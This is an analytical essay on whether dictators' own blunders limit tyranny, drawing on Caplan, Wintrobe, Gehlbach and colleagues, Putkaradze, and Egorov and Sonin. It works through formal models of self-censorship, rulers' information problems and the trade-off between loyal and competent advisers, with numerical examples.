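# Ruler Incompetence and Self-Inflicted Disaster as a Limit on Tyranny

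## The argument that tyrants destroy themselves

Dictators who have escaped every check on their power have often made terrible decisions. Some started wars they could not win, others ruined their own country's farms, and several lost power as a result. A number of writers have drawn the hopeful conclusion that tyranny limits itself. On this view, no tyranny can last forever, because a ruler who silences every critic also silences the people who might have warned of a mistake. The mistakes grow, and sooner or later one of them brings down the regime.

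The novelist George Orwell made a similar argument in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), a reply to the American writer James Burnham, who had predicted that a new kind of planned, centralised society would replace capitalism. Orwell pointed to Germany, whose leaders had attacked the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated and the United States was preparing to fight. He thought blunders of that size were most likely in countries where public opinion has no power, and he expected any empire built on slavery to collapse.

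Set out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. Unconstrained rulers make worse errors than constrained ones.
2. Some of these errors are disasters.
3. Disasters remove rulers or regimes often enough to stop any tyranny from lasting.
4. Nothing a ruler can acquire would remove the errors while leaving the ruler's power intact.

A person could accept the first two claims and still expect some tyrannies to last, because a country can suffer a great deal under a ruler who stays in power. The argument therefore depends largely on how often is "often enough". Suppose a regime has a 10% chance each decade of a disaster that ends it. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000. If the risk is 1% a decade, the regime has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand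 years. Either regime would eventually fall if its risk stayed the same.

If the risk instead shrinks, starting at 10% in the first decade and halving every decade after that, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. This is why the argument needs its last premise. A long list of fallen tyrants is evidence of how often disasters ended regimes when rulers had spies, clerks and statistics to help them. Whether that rate could drop depends on what tools later rulers have, and some writers expect that advanced AI could make a regime permanent.

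### Rulers and regimes

The argument concerns personalist dictators, who decide policy and appointments themselves and whom no party, army or council can overrule or remove. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes Russia as a personalist dictatorship because Vladimir Putin stripped the legislature, the courts and the regional governments of their power to check the president and put loyalists in key posts. In an institutionalised autocracy, by contrast, a party, an officer corps or another body constrains the leader. Constitutions are a poor guide to which kind of regime a country has. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) point out in *New Data Set* that a military regime and a personalist dictatorship may have the same formal institutions and differ in how far the people around the leader can hold the leader back.

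A regime is the group and the rules that govern a country, and it can outlive a ruler. Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat hoping to end his secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and the regime survived. Protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979 and ended the monarchy, but a dictatorship of clerics replaced it. After Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011, members of the old elite helped move the country toward democracy.

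Geddes and colleagues counted how often autocratic regimes outlast their leaders, using data on 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. Out of every hundred changes of leader, about 55 left the regime in place. About 45 ended it, and more than half of those brought in another autocracy, so fewer than 25 led to democracy. They estimate that treating every fallen dictator as a fallen regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50%.

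Geddes and colleagues also distinguish the life of a regime from the unbroken period a country spends under autocracy, which may span several regimes. Iran went from monarchy to theocracy with no democratic interval, so its people got rid of a ruler and a regime but still lived under dictatorship. A tyrant's mistakes free the country's people only if they lead to the end of autocracy itself, which is rarer than the fall of a ruler or a regime. They also report preliminary evidence that countries are less likely to democratise after the fall of a dictator with wide personal discretion over policy, such as Muammar Qaddafi in Libya. If such rulers do lose power through their own mistakes more often than others, their subjects may gain less from it than one would expect.

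A policy disaster is severe harm to a country that results from its ruler's own decision and could have been avoided with the information available at the time. A drought is not a policy disaster, but a famine is if the ruler kept exporting grain during the drought when officials could see the harvest failing. Policy disasters differ from everyday bad government, such as graft and slow growth, which can last for decades. They also differ from losing power. Mao Zedong remained leader of the Chinese Communist Party after the famine of the Great Leap Forward, and Sadat died in office without having caused such a disaster.

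If the argument succeeds, it rules out entrenched tyranny, meaning oppressive rule so secure that it would last for generations or without limit. The careers charity 80,000 Hours calls an extreme version, lasting centuries or millennia, "stable totalitarianism."

### Four kinds of error

Rulers make mistakes for different reasons, and preventing one kind of mistake may not prevent another. Sometimes nobody knows the relevant fact, as when a dictator builds a dam on a fault line that no geologist has mapped. Sometimes other people know but do not tell the dictator, as when provincial governors report that empty granaries are full. A dictator can also hear the truth and refuse to believe it, dismissing a general's photographs of enemy tanks at the border as a bluff. Or the dictator may believe a warning and go ahead anyway, ordering a new battle fleet after ministers have said it will cause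 food shortages that winter.

The dam case could have happened under any government. However many people die, it does not count as a policy disaster, because nobody had the information that would have prevented it. Unchecked power should matter more in the cases of the granaries and the tanks, where the truth could be found but fear or stubbornness kept it from having any effect.

The battle fleet is hard to classify as an error. People normally make an error when they choose something that defeats their own aims, but this dictator wanted ships more than bread, knew that building them would leave people hungry, and got the ships. The harm to the country was avoidable, so the decision is a policy disaster if the hunger is severe enough. Yet it is an error only by the standards of people who would have put bread first. An honest adviser would not have changed the decision, since the ministers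 were already honest. It is an error on the dictator's own terms only if the dictator misjudged something else, such as how the soldiers would react when their families went hungry.

Much of what outsiders take for incompetence in the worst dictatorships may reflect what the rulers wanted. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that twentieth-century governments in Russia, Germany, China and other countries killed over 100 million civilians. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of the brutality to stay in power, and that the rest served to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary*, Caplan also observes that communist regimes failed at consumer goods but did well in the sectors they cared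 about. Empty shops in a country with a working missile programme are therefore poor evidence that its leaders didn't know about the shortages.

### Caplan on why totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan's chapter is also a starting point for the current debate on whether tyranny could become permanent. It is about totalitarian governments, a narrower category than dictatorships in general. Caplan uses the term for governments that try to remake human nature by adopting an all-embracing ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, and central control of the economy, the armed forces and the means of communication.

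In highlights from the chapter posted at Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the best thing to say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they "did not last very long". Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives after Mao's death. Caplan asked whether the regimes' short duration was inherent or accidental. If it was inherent, totalitarianism probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk at all. If it was accidental, and future totalitarians can learn from past failures, totalitarianism is among the most important risks to prevent.

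The self-destruction argument is one way to defend the answer "inherent", but Caplan's own explanation is different. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat, and the others softened when the founder died and milder people took over. Caplan traces this succession problem to the presence of freer countries. If totalitarian rulers let their likely successors see the outside world, the successors lose heart, but if the rulers shut it out, the country falls dangerously behind its rivals.

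In the interview *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Caplan went through the reasons again. He said that totalitarian economies are uncreative, people notice that life is improving elsewhere, and freer countries gain a military edge. The real problem in practice, he said, is that the inner circle stops believing in the system.

Blunders are not among these causes. Elsewhere Caplan comes close to denying that they matter for survival. Caplan (2010) wrote that Soviet leaders behaved worst in the 1930s, when Stalin's collectivisation of farming killed millions, and that the regime was most stable when its elite behaved worst. In this account, it fell because Mikhail Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough to keep it. In the interview, Caplan gave an 80% probability that Stalin would still be ruling if the life-extension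 research he sponsored had worked.

The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, raised an objection to this from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had estimated that longer lives would prolong such regimes only moderately, because dictators fairly often lose power before they die. Caplan answered that this does not apply to truly totalitarian regimes, and that of those discussed, only Pol Pot's in Cambodia, which a Vietnamese invasion overthrew, ended before its leader died. The 80% figure therefore rests on only a handful of regimes. Still, the 1930s are serious evidence against the view that disasters bring tyrants down, since Stalin caused an enormous disaster and died in power two decades later.

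Caplan's list can also be read as evidence that tyrants bring about their own downfall. Hitler started the war that destroyed the Reich, and Pol Pot's forces had been raiding Vietnamese villages before Vietnam invaded. Even a failed succession may be the result of a blunder. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2017) examines every transition to democracy since 1800 and concludes that in about two-thirds of them, the rulers were trying to prevent democracy but made mistakes that let it happen. Common mistakes include starting a war and losing it, beginning limited reforms that get out of hand, and picking a covert democrat as leader. By that standard, the Soviet leadership blundered when it chose Gorbachev.

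This gives the self-destruction argument only limited support. A collective leadership picked Gorbachev, so the choice is not evidence that unconstrained rulers make worse mistakes than constrained ones. Several of the other mistakes Treisman lists, such as calling an election and losing it, removed the ruler from power without harming the country, so they are not policy disasters. Treisman also starts from cases in which democracy arrived, which are not enough to work out how many rulers made the same mistakes and stayed in office.

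The disagreement matters most for a regime with no rivals. Caplan fears a totalitarian world government above all, because it would face no invader and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. It might then last 1,000 or even 10,000 years. In a passage reprinted by Econlib (2008), Caplan put a 5% probability on such a government arising within the next thousand years and lasting a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* called the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than that, and a later 80,000 Hours article gave a rough figure of under 1%. But the later figure covers about one century and Caplan's covers ten, so the two estimates are not far apart.

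In a passage of *1984* that Caplan discussed at Econlib, Orwell considers how a ruling group might block the four routes to its fall: conquest from outside, government so inefficient that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group, and a loss of the will to govern. A world government would have no outside conqueror to fear, and if Caplan is right about morale, its leaders would find it easier to keep the will to govern. That leaves misrule and the discontented middle group. The economist Ludwig von Mises held that dictators must comply with public opinion or face overthrow, but Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, replied that Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline them. If he is right about revolution, a ruler of the whole world could cause one famine after another and stay in power, because there would be no foreign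 army to take advantage of the damage.

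## Why frightened people mislead a ruler

Provincial governors report empty granaries as full because they could lose their posts or their lives for telling the truth. If every dictatorship frightens its officials in this way, that supports the first premise of the self-destruction argument, that unconstrained rulers make worse errors than constrained ones. The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the problem its usual name, the dictator's dilemma. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) begins with the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of any other accomplishment. Greek cities that held musical contests sent him every prize they had for the lyre, and he decided that only the Greeks knew how to listen. Because he could command applause, he could not learn from it whether he played well.

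When a ruler punishes critics, most of them decide that speaking is not worth the risk, and many start praising the ruler. Loyal subjects praise the ruler too, so the ruler cannot tell friends from enemies by their praise and has to guess. A ruler who sees enemies everywhere spends heavily on police and punishes harmless people, which frightens the rest into still more praise. A ruler who takes the praise as sincere may face a revolt unprepared. Wintrobe inferred that the more power dictators hold, the more they have to fear. Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, added that repression alone is therefore not enough, and that successful dictators also win the loyalty of some groups while repressing others.

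Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania seems to have believed the applause was sincere. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) recounts two of his speeches in Bucharest's Palace Square. In August 1968, tens of thousands of people cheered him when he denounced the Warsaw Pact invasion of Czechoslovakia. In late 1989, he spoke from a balcony there to condemn unrest in the city of Timișoara, and a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled jeered him. Video of the speech shows his shock, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

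The threat needed to silence people depends on how much they want to dissent and how bold they are. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models each person as having a wish to dissent, measured from 0 to 1, and a degree of boldness. If the authority sees all dissent, tolerates none and punishes every offence equally, a person speaks out only if their wish multiplied by their boldness exceeds the severity of the punishment. Someone with a wish of 0.5 and a boldness of 2 keeps speaking out until the severity reaches 1. A threatened punishment more severe than the highest such product in the population silences everyone, so the authority never has to carry it out.

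When punishment instead grows with the offence and surveillance is imperfect, people voice mild complaints and tone down serious ones. Equally bold people with serious grievances all tone them down to the same level, so a would-be rebel sounds no angrier than someone with a moderate complaint. The authority in this model counts complete silence as success because it tries only to minimize open dissent and the effort of punishing it, but a real ruler also needs to know what the silent people think.

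### What a good report is worth

Suppose a ruler has 100 officials, 60 of whom have bad news. If 54 of those 60 are too frightened to report it and send good news instead, the ruler receives 94 good reports, 54 of them false, and 6 bad reports.

Before opening an official's report, the ruler should put the chance of trouble in that official's province at 60%. A good report should lower the estimate only to 54 out of 94, or about 57%. If every official were honest, a good report would lower it to zero. A bad report should raise it to 100%, because in this example nobody with good news pretends to have bad news.

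| Share of officials with bad news who hide it | Good reports | Bad reports | Chance that a good report hides trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0% |
| Half | 70 | 30 | 43% |
| Nine in ten | 94 | 6 | 57% |
| All | 100 | 0 | 60% |

The six bad reports are the valuable ones. If the ruler dismisses the officials who sent them, the others will notice, and next year there may be no bad reports at all, which would look like an improvement on paper.

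False alarms do as much damage. Suppose one in ten of the 40 officials with good news reports trouble anyway, perhaps to ruin a neighbour. There are now ten bad reports, of which six are true. A bad report therefore has a 60% chance of being true, the same chance of trouble the ruler assumed before reading it.

A ruler who knew how many officials were lying could correct for it. If one official in ten is honest, six bad reports out of 100 imply that 60 provinces are in trouble. But the ruler cannot learn the rate of honesty from the reports. The same six would arrive if only six provinces were in trouble and every official was honest, or if twelve were in trouble and half the officials lied. A clever ruler therefore knows that the reports are nearly worthless and a credulous one thinks the country is doing well, but neither knows which provinces need grain.

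### Mobilise or gamble

A dictator's ignorance alone is not enough to establish Wintrobe's conclusion that more powerful dictators are less secure, because the police who frighten people into silence can also put down a revolt. Gehlbach and colleagues built their model to weigh these two effects.

The model has two players, a ruler and an opposition, who both want power. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither player knows which. Both begin with the same estimate of the chance that the ruler is popular, say 40%. They then see a public signal, such as the mood of a crowd. A popular ruler always appears popular. An unpopular ruler sometimes appears popular too, and this happens more often in more repressive regimes because more people fake their support.

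The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces. The opposition sees this decision and chooses whether to mount a challenge. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised. Mobilising costs less in a more repressive regime, where the security forces are already on the payroll.

If the signal shows open discontent, the ruler has no dilemma. Everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular, so the ruler mobilises and the opposition stays at home. The difficulty comes when the signal shows support. Write p for the initial chance that the ruler is popular and q for the chance that an unpopular ruler appears popular. After a show of support, the chance that the ruler really is popular is

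p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p is 40% and q is 90%, this is 0.40 / 0.94, or about 43%. These are the same numbers as in the officials' example, with popularity in place of good news.

What happens next depends on how repressive the regime is. Suppose power is worth 1 to either side, and the opposition gives up 0.3 whenever it mounts a challenge. The opposition does not challenge the ruler as long as the chance that he is unpopular is no more than 30%, which holds while q is below about 29%. In such a mild regime, a cheering crowd is good evidence that the ruler is popular, the opposition believes it, and the ruler is safe without mobilising.

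At 90%, the opposition does not believe the crowd and will challenge a ruler who has not mobilised. Mobilising guarantees survival but wastes money if the ruler is in fact popular. Holding back saves the money, but the ruler survives only if the support is genuine, which has a 43% chance. If mobilising costs 0.7, holding back is better, because mobilising leaves the ruler with 0.3 and holding back gives an expected 0.43. If it costs 0.5, mobilising is better.

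Gehlbach and colleagues find that a ruler gambles on not mobilising force only at intermediate levels of repression, and only when the initial chance of being popular is low enough. In a highly repressive regime, force costs so little and praise is so uninformative that the ruler always mobilises and always survives. This is a problem for the self-destruction argument, because the harshest rulers in the model are as ignorant as Wintrobe feared but stay in power by paying for soldiers they may not need.

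The model has weaknesses as a guide to real regimes. It assumes that mobilised troops always obey. It also uses one number, the regime's repressiveness, to set both the quality of the ruler's information and how easily he can use force, though a real ruler might improve one without the other. Nobody has measured where any actual dictatorship falls on this scale. The model doesn't quite fit Ceaușescu, the case that introduces it, because its ruler knows the odds and bets on them, whereas Ceaușescu was apparently oblivious.

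A partly honest election can ease the dilemma. The ruler lets some opponents stand and some observers in, so that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one wins only some of the time. In the example above, the best design gives an unpopular ruler about a 32% chance of a fraudulent victory, which is just low enough for the opposition to find a victory convincing. The ruler's chance of surviving without mobilising rises from 43% to 61%.

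Even a manipulated election can go wrong for a ruler. Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile had to step down after losing votes they had allowed. Holding elections does not necessarily make a regime milder, either. In the final version of *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2025), Gehlbach, Luo, Anton Shirikov and Dmitriy Vorobyev conclude that manipulating information can allow for more repression. A ruler without elections may limit repression so that displays of support remain believable, while a ruler who holds them can be harsher. The effect can reverse where a repressive state is easy to build, since elections may then replace some of the repression.

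Elections may also serve other purposes. Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen (2024), in *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections*, count five functions that researchers have attributed to them. They trace the differences between these accounts to assumptions about the type of dictator and who knows what.

### Choosing the amount of fear

*A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, reached a result more favorable to dictators. In its model, a government wants a citizen to do something, such as stay at home instead of protesting. The country is in either a good or a bad state, and the citizen will stay at home willingly only if a good state seems likely enough. The government chooses how much bad news to suppress, and suppressed news reaches neither the citizen nor the government. If bad news gets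 out, the government uses force to keep the citizen at home.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that things are good, and the citizen protests unless that chance is at least 50%. With no news at all, the citizen would always protest, so the government would always have to use force. If the government instead suppresses two-thirds of the bad news, a citizen who sees no bad news works out that the chance is now 50% and stays at home. Bad news gets out only 20% of the time, and the government needs force only then. If the government suppressed nine-tenths of the bad news, seeing none would not reassure the citizen enough to stay at home.

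The government can also get informed people to censor themselves. In an extension of the model, a small elite knows the state of the country and gets some satisfaction from telling the truth. The government threatens to punish this elite whenever it has to use force against the public, and by adjusting the penalty it can bring self-censorship as close as it likes to the level it wants, two-thirds. The government is often ignorant as a result, but this does it no harm, because the public stays at home exactly when the government has not heard the bad news. Even a private source of information would not improve its position.

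In their conference abstract *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) concluded that the dilemma "disappears entirely" for a ruler who can induce any level of self-censorship. They thought such control unusual, but expected that other rulers could recover much of the loss through propaganda.

To use this escape, the ruler must know how suspicious the public is and how much the elite values speaking out, or he cannot set the penalty correctly. Frightened people will not volunteer either fact. In the later model, fear and force are parts of one apparatus, so the ruler cannot adjust them separately.

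A larger limitation of both models is that the ruler needs information only to stay in power. In these models, the government loses nothing from a failed harvest if the public stays quiet. A ruler could therefore solve the dilemma as Gehlbach and colleagues describe it and still cause a policy disaster.

### Advisers who cannot take back a lie

The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze approached the problem from the side of policy. In a model first released in 2023 and revised the next year, Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, describes a dictator who sets a target, such as steel production, and tries to correct any departure from it. Let v be the true gap between output and the plan, and e the part of the gap that the advisers conceal. The dictator sees only v − e. Two equations govern what follows:

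dv = −α(v − e)dt + σdW

de = −k·g(e, v)dt

The first equation describes the dictator's corrections, which act on the visible gap at speed α, and random shocks of size σ, such as bad weather. The second equation describes how the lie grows. The function g is never negative, so concealment of a shortfall never shrinks. Concealment grows faster when the true gap is larger.

If steel output is 10 million tonnes below plan and the advisers admit to 2 million, the dictator orders remedies for 2 million. The remaining 8 million go uncorrected and new shocks add to them. The advisers then have more to hide. They cannot confess, because the shortfall would appear to grow suddenly and the dictator would blame them.

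Putkaradze assumed that an order takes about two months to carry out, then simulated the results. In the first year or so, the gap shrinks to roughly a tenth of its original size because new advisers have not yet started lying. It then grows, and after twelve and a half years it is several times its original size. The dictator notices little, because the lie grows almost as fast as the gap. Making the dictator's control ten times stronger only halves the size of the failure, and averaging the views of several advisers does not prevent it.

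The simulations are more stable when an astute adviser takes back small lies while the true gap is still small enough to hide the correction. Many of these runs stay stable for forty years, although several shocks in quick succession can still disrupt them. Putkaradze doubts that dictators would often appoint such an adviser, since they also want loyalty.

The empirical support is very thin. The only historical test uses Soviet grain figures from 1928 to 1940. Putkaradze treated the official figures as the target and the difference between them and lower Western estimates as the true gap. He then chose parameters that made the curve fit this gap, so the fit does not show that the curve can predict anything, and another steadily rising curve might have fit as well. The official figures may also have misled the public more than they misled Stalin.

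The speed at which advisers become corrupt has an equally weak basis. Putkaradze derived it from the eight to ten years after which democracies usually change leaders, so the model is not independent evidence that dictators decline on that timetable. The long decline follows largely from the assumption that lies never shrink. The model also has no mechanism for the dictator's fall. Putkaradze suggests that failure could eventually lead to a coup or democratic elections, but the Soviet regime lasted another half-century after his data end.

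### How rulers have tried to find out

Dictators have long known that their subjects lie to them, and many have set up other channels of information. In remarks for the NCUSCR, a US non-profit concerned with relations with China, the political scientist Martin Dimitrov pointed out that if the dilemma were insoluble, coups and revolutions should be more likely, yet some dictatorships last a very long time. Single-party communist regimes outlast every other kind of dictatorship. Dimitrov argues that they developed ways to reduce the problem, only some of which depend on citizens volunteering information. But these regimes are mostly institutionalised autocracies, so their success is weaker evidence about personalist rulers.

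Secret police can report discontent to the ruler without letting the public learn how widespread it is. Their presence also makes people more careful about what they say. Talgatova (2026) notes in the review *Information Control in Autocracies* that monitoring can discourage journalists, activists and others who provide information, and can provoke the opposition it is supposed to detect. Using a formal model in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong finds that citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can frighten them, but that surveillance can also give them a chance to coordinate when they have access to public information.

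According to the Wilson Center's *Ensuring Compliance*, international pressure over human rights forced communist Bulgaria to replace some of its harsher methods from the 1970s with rewards for volunteer informants, which reduced its ability to suppress dissent. Rewards can also lead to false alarms, because an informer who earns more by finding enemies has a motive to invent them. In the officials' example, a few false alarms were enough to make bad reports worthless.

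People write petitions because they want something fixed. Dimitrov's *What the Party Wanted to Know* describes how the Bulgarian Communist Party used citizens' complaints to gauge public opinion. People keep complaining only if the government sometimes acts on their complaints and does not punish them for writing, so a ruler who wants this information has to spend money on some of what they ask for and give up some freedom to punish.

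Complaints can also end up with the people they are about. In 1958 a district newspaper in Soviet Uzbekistan published complaints from a man named Nikolaenko about the postal service, abuses on a pig farm and an unsanitary vegetable plot. He met one obstacle after another, mostly from the people he was complaining about or their friends.

A ruler can also tolerate some criticism in the press. Putkaradze cites research showing that autocracies with few natural resources tend to allow freer media to encourage better government. But newspapers inform everyone at once, so farmers who read about angry farmers in the next province learn that they are not alone. Chinese censors have tried to separate useful criticism from dangerous criticism. Studies that Talgatova reviews find that the censors concentrate on posts that could help people organise, and that they are more permissive toward some complaints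 about government performance than toward challenges to the Communist Party's primacy.

Even under this compromise, some information never reaches the ruler. Local censors may not tell their superiors what they have deleted, and private firms may suppress more than the ruler asked for. Talgatova cites a study in which Russian media companies disproportionately removed advertisements with anti-regime messages without an explicit order from the state. A complaint about a corrupt county official has a fair chance of getting through. Complaints that the ruler's own plan is failing could prevent a policy disaster, but they are less likely to get through because they come much closer to challenging the ruler.

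## Why rulers choose loyal advisers over able ones

A ruler who cannot trust the reports of frightened officials could hire a few very able advisers, but able people are dangerous to a dictator. An adviser who can tell when the ruler is in trouble can also tell when a rival's offer is worth taking. A less able adviser is less sure who will win, and so has more reason to stay loyal. This loyalty-competence trade-off can lead a ruler to knowingly choose bad advice.

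The economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) give the most developed account of why rulers choose loyal advisers over able ones in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*. They point out that Putin has come to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials, and that he has given senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Their theory covers dictatorships in general and is meant to explain how a rational ruler with plenty of expert agencies can be so badly advised that he starts a war like the one in Ukraine.

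### When an adviser betrays

In their model, a ruler faces a challenge from a rival. The ruler is vulnerable with probability q and otherwise secure, but does not know which. A safe policy, such as bringing loyal regiments into the capital, costs C and always defeats the rival. A risky policy, such as leaving the regiments on the border, costs nothing, but a vulnerable ruler who adopts it falls.

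The ruler hires an adviser of competence θ, the probability that the adviser reads the situation correctly, which ranges from 1/2 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty). The adviser also learns what reward, R, the rival would give for help. The ruler knows how such rewards vary but not what this adviser stands to gain. If the ruler survives, an honest adviser earns a wage, w, and a liar suffers a punishment, π, because the winner of the struggle finds out afterwards what the adviser really saw.

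An adviser who sees no danger has nothing to gain by lying. One who sees danger has a choice. Reporting it leads the ruler to take the safe policy, and the adviser collects w. Saying that all is well leads the ruler to take the risky one. If the danger is real, the ruler then falls and the rival pays R. If the adviser misread the situation, the ruler survives and punishes the lie. The chance that the danger is real, once the adviser has seen signs of it, is

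qθ / [qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ)].

Suppose q is 0.3, the wage is 0.5 and the punishment is 4.5. For an adviser with θ = 0.9, the chance is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%. Lying therefore brings R 79% of the time and a loss of 4.5 the other 21%, while honesty brings a certain 0.5. Lying pays if R is above about 1.8. In general, the adviser betrays the ruler when R exceeds a threshold:

R* = w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)](w + π).

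For an adviser with θ = 0.85, the danger is real only 71% of the time, and the threshold is about 2.6. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, most offers are small and a few are large. The abler adviser then lies about a threat 17% of the time, and the less able one about 8%.

Egorov and Sonin's first proposition is that the threshold rises with the wage and the punishment, and falls as the adviser becomes more competent or the ruler more likely to be vulnerable. The formula also shows why a ruler cannot simply frighten a brilliant adviser into loyalty. The punishment affects the threshold only through a term multiplied by 1 − θ, the adviser's chance of being wrong. An adviser who is never wrong will betray the ruler for anything above the ordinary wage, because that adviser lies only when the ruler is sure to fall and so cannot punish anyone.

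### What the ruler trades away

A ruler can fall because the adviser saw the danger and lied, or because the adviser honestly missed it. Write F(R*) for the chance that the rival's offer is no higher than the threshold. The chance of falling is then

p = qθ[1 − F(R*)] + q(1 − θ).

A more competent adviser makes the first term larger and the second smaller. With the numbers above, the results are:

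| Adviser's competence (θ) | Chance of lying after seeing danger | Chance that the ruler falls | Chance that the ruler pays for the safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 61% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 10.9% | 21.5% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 7.5% | 28.4% |
| 0.85 | 8% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| 0.80 | 3% | 6.8% | 36.8% |

In this example, a perfectly informed adviser is the most dangerous to the ruler. Less able advisers are more loyal, but below an ability of about 0.84, their extra honest mistakes outweigh their extra loyalty.

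Replacing the 0.9 adviser with the 0.85 adviser lowers the ruler's chance of falling by about one percentage point and raises the chance of adopting the safe policy by nearly five. The less competent adviser is therefore the better choice when the ruler's loss from falling is more than about 4.8 times the burden of the safe policy. Egorov and Sonin's second proposition gives the general rule that rulers choose less competent advisers when they have more to lose and more competent ones when precautions are more burdensome.

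The effect is modest in this example. With these numbers, Egorov and Sonin's conditions limit the analysis to rulers for whom losing is between about 3.3 and 10 times as bad as the safe policy. A ruler free to pick any adviser would choose one with a competence of about 0.89 at the low end of that range and about 0.86 at the high end. If losing were only twice as bad as the safe policy, the ruler would still gain from advice and would choose a somewhat abler adviser, with a competence of about 0.93. The analysis leaves out rulers above about 10 times, who on the model's assumptions do best to hire nobody and always play safe, and so never fall. Other numbers could give a wider gap, but the model does not show that every frightened dictator will surround himself with incompetents.

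The effect on the ruler's survival matters more for the self-destruction argument. The ruler makes the wrong choice about 16% of the time with the 0.85 adviser and about 13% with the 0.9 adviser, counting both unnecessary precautions and fatal gambles. But fatal gambles are rarer with the less able adviser, so the ruler is less likely to lose power despite making more mistakes overall.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. If losing becomes worse for a ruler and nothing else changes, a sensible ruler switches advisers only if the switch makes losing less likely. Egorov and Sonin write that rulers with less at stake appoint abler people and so have a better chance of surviving the next struggle, but their equations imply that these rulers are less likely to survive it. Rulers accept some of the incompetence in their circle in exchange for security.

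Choosing loyal advisers over able ones also harms the country. Egorov and Sonin's model covers only advice about threats to the ruler, but they add, outside the equations, that a dull inner circle will also give poor advice when the ruler's survival is not directly at stake. They think the great blunders of dictators happened because advisers failed to see or mention the likely consequences, not because of treason. That is plausible, since the same few people often advise a dictator on plots, harvests and foreign armies. But the model does not show whether these wider mistakes eventually bring the ruler down.

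### How repression raises the stakes

Egorov and Sonin then let the game repeat. After each struggle, the winner decides whether to execute or spare the loser. A ruler who spares the loser will face a challenge in the next period, while one who executes the loser may get a quiet period before a new challenger appears but gains a lasting reputation for killing rivals. Future winners will consider that reputation when deciding whether to spare the ruler, who might return to power and kill them.

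Past repression therefore makes losing power worse for a ruler. A ruler who has spared rivals might expect exile, with some hope of a comeback, and consider losing four times as bad as the safe policy. In the example, that ruler does slightly better with the 0.9 adviser. A ruler who has executed rivals might expect to be executed too, and consider losing eight times as bad. That ruler does better with the 0.85 adviser, and has a stronger motive to keep killing, since a bad reputation cannot get any worse. Egorov and Sonin call the result a "degenerate autocracy", in which repression and poor advice reinforce each other.

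The cycle of executions is not inevitable. In Egorov and Sonin's model, there is always an equilibrium in which every winner executes the loser, because a ruler who expects to be killed after losing, whether or not he spared others, gains nothing from mercy. Under some conditions there is also an equilibrium in which no winner executes the loser. Mercy is easier to sustain when execution is a worse fate for the loser and when killing a rival does less to prevent new challenges. Egorov and Sonin note that 17 of Mexico's 54 nineteenth-century leaders held office more than once, and that General Santa Anna returned at least five times. In mixed cases, a run of executions can end when a feared politician dies of natural causes.

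In this model, a repressive ruler may be badly advised and still be hard to remove. Suppose that executing a rival buys a quiet period half the time. On average, the ruler then faces two challenges every three periods and, with the 0.85 adviser, has about a 4.3% chance of falling per period. A ruler who spares rivals and keeps the 0.9 adviser has a 7.5% chance. The basic model has no route to democracy, so another dictator replaces either ruler who falls, and the tyranny may continue through frequent, violent changes of ruler.

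### Paranoia, purges and coup-proofing

The model assumes a suspicious ruler who knows how much rivals tend to offer, but real dictators may overestimate it. Distrust protects a ruler up to a point, and beyond that it only makes the government worse. Suppose losing is six times as bad as adopting the safe policy, so that the best adviser has a competence of about 0.87. A ruler who wrongly believes that rivals offer twice as much as they do would choose one with a competence of about 0.80. The ruler's true chance of falling would be 6.8% instead of 6.7%, while unnecessary precautions would rise from about 8% of the time to about 14%.

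Dictators fear the army most because soldiers can remove them quickly. Coup-proofing means organising, purging or dividing the armed forces so that they cannot overthrow the ruler, which usually makes them worse at fighting. A ruler can promote officers from his own region or family, set up rival forces that watch one another, move commanders around before they build a following, or keep the army short of money. Egorov and Sonin cite a model by McMahon and Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general available and keeps the general in check by underfunding the army.

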